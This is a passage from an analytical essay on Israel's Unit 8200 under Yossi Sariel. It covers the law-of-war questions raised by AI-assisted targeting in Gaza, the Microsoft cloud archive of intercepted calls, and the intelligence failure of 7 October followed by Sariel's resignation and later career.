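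The IDF's account of the weapons used may not conflict with that of Abraham's sources, who were talking only about strikes on junior suspects. The IDF said that a clear majority of the munitions in its strikes were precision-guided. Abraham cites a US intelligence estimate that 45 per cent of the IDF's air-dropped munitions were unguided, which would leave a majority of 55 per cent, though not a very clear one.

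### Three rules of war

The IDF is right that the law allows it to attack a member of an armed group's military wing, even a junior one, and Human Rights Watch accepts that it may attack a valid target at home. The difficulty is knowing that he is a member, because the rule of distinction requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The law sets no threshold for that doubt, and no commander is ever certain. But the 90 per cent figure describes the list as a whole, and an officer who has 20 seconds and does not look at the evidence can't tell whether a particular man on it is an obvious case or a doubtful one. Human Rights Watch argues that a suspicion score in effect replaces the presumption of civilian status with its opposite.

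Proportionality concerns the civilians near the target. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars the limit was often zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more. An order the next day allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and the leadership removed that cap two days later. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to troops.

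The IDF acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed but maintained that they were lawful. A ceiling of 20 is compatible with the law if officers still weigh each strike beneath it. One of Abraham's sources, a targeting officer called A., said they did not, and that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist." Sarah Harrison, a former US Defense Department lawyer, told The Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate on some occasions but definitely not on others. A fixed allowance also does not account for the known error rate. If one marked man in ten is not a militant, the military should expect less advantage from each strike.

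Under the rule of precautions, the amount of checking required depends on what is feasible. The IDF pointed to the scale of the attack on Israel, Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. But some IDF units waited to hear a man speak about his part in Hamas before confirming him as a target, which suggests that other units could have done more than listen for a male voice.

Checks on who else was in the house were no better. Officers often estimated the number of people from neighbourhood averages, as in the green-light method that a soldier described to The Washington Post. In November 2023 a strike near Gaza City hit a house where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. Two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 people were sheltering there and that at least 42 died. The IDF said it was aiming at a tunnel, so Lavender had no known part in this strike,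 but officers used the same kind of estimate for people Lavender had marked.

### Automation bias and human policy

Critics often attribute the brief checks to automation bias. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept relying on a machine's output even when other information contradicted it. B. showed signs of this when he said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. His preference is understandable, but a calmer human reviewer with more time was also an option.

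Automation bias is a weak explanation for much of the rest, because it describes people who are free to disagree with a machine but don't. Abraham's sources said they had to treat Lavender's output more or less as an order. Training them to be more sceptical would have changed little while that instruction was in place.

There is good evidence that human policy mattered more than software. The order raising the limit to 20 civilians was issued about two weeks before the military approved the sweeping use of Lavender. Kingsley also describes two attacks on the same man, Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander. In 2014 the military telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on his house, and everyone, including him, escaped. On 10 October 2023 it bombed his siblings' home without warning, killing him and, according to his brother, 20 members of his extended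 family. Israel had known who he was for at least nine years, but its rules on warnings and civilian deaths had changed.

Israel used an AI audio tool to find Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander it killed in late October 2023, The New York Times reported in 2025. The tool gave an approximate location from his phone calls, and people made the decision to bomb it. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, estimated that the strike killed at least 125 other people. Three officers told Kingsley that this was among the few cases in which commanders could approve endangering more than 100 civilians.

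Even so, the software contributed to the death toll. If officers had lacked names, addresses and alerts, an order to attack every junior fighter would have led to far fewer strikes. Lavender and Where's Daddy? increased the number of strikes, while policy allowed more people to die in each one. If the policy had allowed no civilian deaths, officers could have used the same tracking to wait until a man was alone.

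### The casualty database of 2025

In August 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian published figures from another database, which the Military Intelligence Directorate uses to record militants' deaths. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, the database contained 47,653 names from the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. As of May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as killed, 7,330 certainly and 1,570 probably. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted 53,000 dead. If all 8,900 are in that count, the other 83 per cent were civilians.

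That last step is open to question. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the list leaves out militants whose bodies nobody could identify and people who fought without belonging to either group, so it probably understates the number of fighters killed. The ministry's total probably also understates the number of dead, which would skew the result in the opposite direction. Israel Hayom's *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data* (2025) rejected the three outlets' reading. The IDF did not dispute the figures in its first statement, which +972 had requested in late July. Three weeks later it told the Guardian that they were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems, but it gave no alternative figures.

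Even if the figures are exact, they don't measure Lavender's effect. They cover 19 months of war and deaths from every cause, including ground fighting and strikes on senior commanders, while the mass bombing of junior suspects may have lasted only weeks. The names reportedly come from the groups' own captured documents, not from a machine's scores. Measuring the effect would require matching each strike to the score that prompted it and to the people it killed, but according to the officers, the military had stopped identifying the people killed in strikes on junior suspects.

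## Sariel's command, the failure of 7 October and his resignation

Sariel had commanded Unit 8200 for just over two and a half years when Hamas attacked. He had carried out much of the programme in his book by adding engineers, collecting more data on more people and forming a partnership with an American cloud company. The attack still surprised the unit, although one of its analysts had described Hamas's preparations three months earlier. Some former commanders blame the reforms. Sariel took responsibility, but he argued that Israeli intelligence had not changed its beliefs about Hamas despite having good information.

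### A unit of engineers

The Washington Post gives the fullest account of the reorganisation. One of its sources said that by 7 October 2023, 60 per cent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technical roles, twice the share of a decade earlier. Three sources said that under Sariel and other intelligence leaders the unit cut Arabic language specialists, removed several leaders considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. It is not clear how many specialists or leaders left.

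Sariel can't be responsible for the whole change, since he commanded the unit for less than a third of that decade. Former military leaders said the unit had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years when he arrived. Kochavi, the chief of staff who appointed him, also believed strongly in AI. But Sariel sped up the change. He championed dividing the intelligence work into what commanders called "AI factories", which designed hundreds of algorithms and shared their predictions across the chain of command. An app called Hunter gave soldiers on the battlefield direct access to information, much as his book had recommended.

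Former commanders met to discuss their worries about a "religious attitude toward AI" in the unit. Two former senior leaders said an internal audit had found that some Arabic-processing systems failed to interpret key slang words and phrases. Two people also described an audit that found a language tool less accurate than a human officer would have been.

The best-known example is *batikh*, or watermelon, which Hamas operatives often used as a code word for a bomb. The software could not distinguish a coded conversation from one about fruit. The Jerusalem Post attributes this finding to the audit, but The Washington Post attributes it to a person familiar with the work, who was complaining about the number of intercepts and did not want to hear about "every watermelon in Gaza".

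A good Arabic linguist would often hear the difference, which is a reason to keep linguists. But the best argument for the reforms is that the unit was intercepting far more than its linguists could ever listen to. Misztal, the policy analyst whom the IDF briefed on its AI in 2021, also defended the reforms, arguing that finding an enemy's weapons sooner makes a war shorter and less deadly. A professor who knew Sariel in Washington recalled that he believed the technology was moving "faster than anybody realises" and that Israel had to keep up.

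These are good reasons to add machines, but they do less to justify removing people who can tell when the machines are wrong. The unit seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'* reports that after the attack the unit tried to recruit more Arabic speakers, including some to evaluate and criticise its AI systems.

In March 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was training a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. Reservists with experience at technology companies helped to build it. A model trained on everyday speech may interpret slang better than the older tools did, but someone who knows the slang still has to check its output.

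### The Microsoft project

Sariel's interest in mass surveillance dates from the stabbings and car-rammings of 2015, when he was intelligence officer of Central Command. An officer who worked for him at the time said his response was "tracking everyone, all the time", according to The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'*, part of a joint investigation published on 6 August 2025. One system from that period, "noisy message", scans text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank and rates each one for risk based on its wording.

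Sariel wanted to keep the phone calls of millions of people. Calls take up much more storage space than texts, and the unit's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, which draws on the same investigation.

In November 2021 Sariel met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at the company's headquarters near Seattle. Unit 8200 wanted to move up to 70 per cent of its data, including top secret material, to Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. According to internal records seen by The Guardian, Sariel spoke of "sensitive workloads" and does not appear to have said that he meant to store phone calls. Nadella suggested that the unit start with certain workloads and move gradually towards 70 per cent, and called the partnership "so critical", according to the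 same records.

Microsoft said that Nadella attended only the last ten minutes, that nobody discussed what the data contained and that he did not personally endorse the project. The two accounts conflict over the endorsement but agree on much else. In ten minutes, Nadella could have encouraged a large customer without learning much about its data. Some of Microsoft's staff in Israel, including former members of Unit 8200, appear to have known what the unit hoped to achieve.

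The system began operating in 2022. It usually keeps calls for about a month, so an officer who becomes interested in someone can listen to that person's earlier calls. Previously the unit had to select people before recording them. Sariel's book had argued for this change.

The scale of the surveillance is uncertain, because "a million calls an hour" was a slogan inside the unit, not a measurement. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. A million three-minute calls an hour, kept for 30 days, would total only 36 million hours. Either the unit kept many calls for much longer or most of the data was something else, and some of it may have belonged to other military units.

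Three sources from the unit said the stored calls had helped officers prepare air strikes in Gaza. When planning to strike someone in a crowded area, officers would examine the calls of people nearby. One source said that in the West Bank, officers used the archive to find an "excuse" to arrest someone when they lacked a good reason. Several sources insisted that the archive had also prevented deadly attacks on Israelis. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it, just as they cannot check the similar claim in Sariel's book.

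Some people in the unit disliked the project for other reasons. One source told +972 Magazine that moving the data to Microsoft cost much more than buying servers would have, and others did not want to store sensitive intelligence abroad. Sariel went ahead despite these concerns and a 2022 warning from Israel's Justice Ministry that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

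When the investigation appeared, Microsoft said it had never known that anyone was using its services for the surveillance of civilians, and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The IDF first replied that it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements. After publication, it denied that Microsoft was storing or processing data with the IDF, or had ever done so.

Microsoft's next steps made that denial hard to believe. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms prohibited the alleged use. On 25 September its president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for an unnamed "unit within the Israel Ministry of Defense".

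The reviewers looked only at Microsoft's own business records, because the company does not open customers' files in such an investigation. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The evidence shows that Microsoft was storing data for the Israeli defence establishment, but it does not prove that the files were phone calls. Smith added that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

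The withdrawal may have had little practical effect. According to Guardian sources cited by GeekWire, the data had been moved in early August, and the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Sariel wanted cloud companies to become as close to the state as the makers of fighter jets, but his book neglected the possibility that one might cut off service. Microsoft turned off part of its service after a newspaper investigation and months of protest by its employees.

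### What the unit knew before 7 October

The warnings that attracted most attention after the attack came from a veteran chief warrant officer in Unit 8200 who specialised in Hamas and whom the IDF identifies only as V. In the months before the attack, she compared intelligence gathered over a long period with what Hamas was doing on the ground. She concluded that the group was preparing to attack in several places at once, on a much larger scale than the IDF was ready for.

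On 6 July 2023 she sent a message headed "Death in a kibbutz, at any price". *She Warned Before 7 October* (Kempinski 2026, in Hebrew) describes its contents. In late May two companies of the Nukhba, Hamas's commando force, had held a long exercise with senior Hamas figures present. The fighters used jeeps and motorcycles and practised shooting down aircraft. They also broke into a mock kibbutz, took it over and raised Hamas flags on its synagogue and secretariat building. Another part of the exercise, on attacking a military base, included instructions to kill the staff.

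V. had described the kind of attack that followed, though in the published messages she did not predict a date. The Washington Post reports that an experienced female analyst who had uncovered Hamas's plans could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. The newspaper does not name her, but the description fits V.

At least one warning of this kind reached someone outside the unit. In September 2026 the IDF dismissed the lieutenant colonel who had been the Gaza Division's intelligence officer on 7 October. Swan (2026), in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*, reports that he had allegedly called a non-commissioned officer's detailed warnings "completely imaginary". Swan does not say whether the non-commissioned officer was V. The lieutenant colonel also allegedly disregarded warning signs from the surveillance soldiers at the Nahal Oz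 base.

The IDF first honoured V. publicly on 4 October 2026, nearly three years after the attack. Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, gave her a certificate of appreciation at a ceremony on the lessons of the attack. He called her a clear example of intellectual courage and said the army must not tolerate the suppression of critical thinking.

In summaries of its internal inquiries published in February 2025, the IDF concluded that it had misread Hamas's intentions and underestimated its abilities, having believed that the group was more interested in governing Gaza than in a large war. Zamir then appointed a committee under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, to judge the quality of these inquiries. In November 2025 the committee reported a "long-standing systemic and organisational failure", according to Naharnet's *Israeli army sacks several generals over October 7 attack* (2025). It also found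 that the military had failed to raise the alarm despite having "exceptional, high-quality information".

The committee considered some of the earlier inquiries inadequate. Ynet's *IDF ousts commanders over Oct. 7* reports that the committee also found nobody had examined how intelligence officers handled "Jericho Wall", their name for the various versions of Hamas's attack plan, and left that for a future investigation. This is a serious gap, because the history of that plan would show who read the warnings and why they set them aside. By September 2026 Israel still had no independent state commission of inquiry.

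### Machines or assumptions

Two former senior commanders told The Washington Post that the intense focus on AI was a significant reason why the attack surprised Israel. They argued mainly that the emphasis on technology had eroded the unit's "culture of warning", in which junior analysts could go over their bosses' heads and brief senior commanders directly. If they are right, the unit had also departed from Sariel's book, which recommended as little hierarchy as possible.

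Sariel gave a different explanation in his resignation letter. He wrote that the unit had collected and distributed detailed information on Hamas's plans, but that this information "failed to shatter the basic intelligence and military assumptions", either in the unit or among its partners (Israel Hayom, *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation, concedes intel lapses*). This explanation suits Sariel, who had spent years promoting AI, because it blames mistaken assumptions and spreads responsibility to other agencies. His critics, who spoke anonymously, may also have had motives, particularly any who lost influence in the reorganisation.

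The evidence so far favours Sariel's explanation. V.'s messages and the Turgeman committee's findings both indicate that the unit had the information, so faulty Arabic software is not needed to explain why Israel failed to take the threat seriously. If the Gaza Division officer did dismiss a warning from an NCO, nothing inside Unit 8200 had stopped that warning from reaching the division.

The surveillance soldiers at Nahal Oz are an even better test. They watched the border on screens, were not part of Unit 8200 and had not been through Sariel's reforms, yet their warnings reportedly got the same response. Israel had a similar failure in 1973, long before it used machine learning. Its intelligence chiefs had ample information about Egyptian and Syrian preparations for war but discounted it because they were convinced Egypt was not ready to fight.

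AI could still have made the failure worse. A linguist whom the unit had cut might have supported V., and a commander who trusted the old system of warnings might have met her. Better understanding of Arabic might also have helped on the last night, when the unit needed a clear sign that the attack was imminent. Nobody has published the evidence that would settle this, such as how many of the lost specialists had worked on Hamas or how the unit handled V.'s requests for a meeting.

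Sariel's letter supports a broader version of the criticism. He admitted that the army should not have based its readiness on expecting Unit 8200 to obtain a "golden" report when the moment came. He also wrote that one cannot rely on "SIGINT deterrence" (SIGINT is signals intelligence), according to the Israel National News translation. The original almost certainly said "warning", since the Hebrew words for "deterrence" and "warning" differ only in the order of two letters. Misztal had observed the same confidence in 2021, when Israeli officers believed that their sensors gave them "a very good picture" of Gaza.

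This overconfidence in surveillance is older than AI and does not depend on it. Sariel's reforms probably encouraged it by making the unit's collection larger and more impressive. The Microsoft archive had been running for more than a year by 7 October and did not prevent the attack, although it initially focused on the West Bank. More recordings were of limited use while the people interpreting them thought Hamas did not want a war.

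### Resignation and dismissal

Sariel announced his resignation on 12 September 2024, according to *Unit 8200 commander resigns* (Bohbot, 2024). He wrote that he was fully responsible for the unit's part in the failure, and that he had not made clear how close Hamas's commandos were to Israeli communities or how little room for error this left. "I bow my head," he added. His superiors were to set the handover date, and he left the post in December.

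He resigned over 7 October, not the targeting of Gaza. In the published parts of his resignation letter, he apologises for the failure to protect Israelis but not for the Gospel, Lavender or the deaths of Palestinian civilians.

The IDF later dismissed Sariel from reserve duty, also over the attack. On 23 November 2025, after the Turgeman report, Zamir summoned a group of senior officers to tell them his decisions. Sariel did not come, citing his schedule, so Zamir dismissed him by telephone. According to Ynet, which spells his name "Sharel", he replied that he had already taken responsibility and asked for forgiveness, and had not intended to continue in the reserves. The dismissal was therefore largely symbolic.

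In February 2026 Sariel joined the management of Decart, an AI company founded by two of his former subordinates. Calcalist's *Former Unit 8200 commander Yossi Sariel joins AI unicorn Decart* described the company as embodying the technology that critics say Israeli intelligence relied on too heavily. He also co-founded Alma Labs, which sells AI teaching tools for middle schools and has begun talks with several government offices, according to The Yeshiva World's *EX-8200 CHIEF* (2026).
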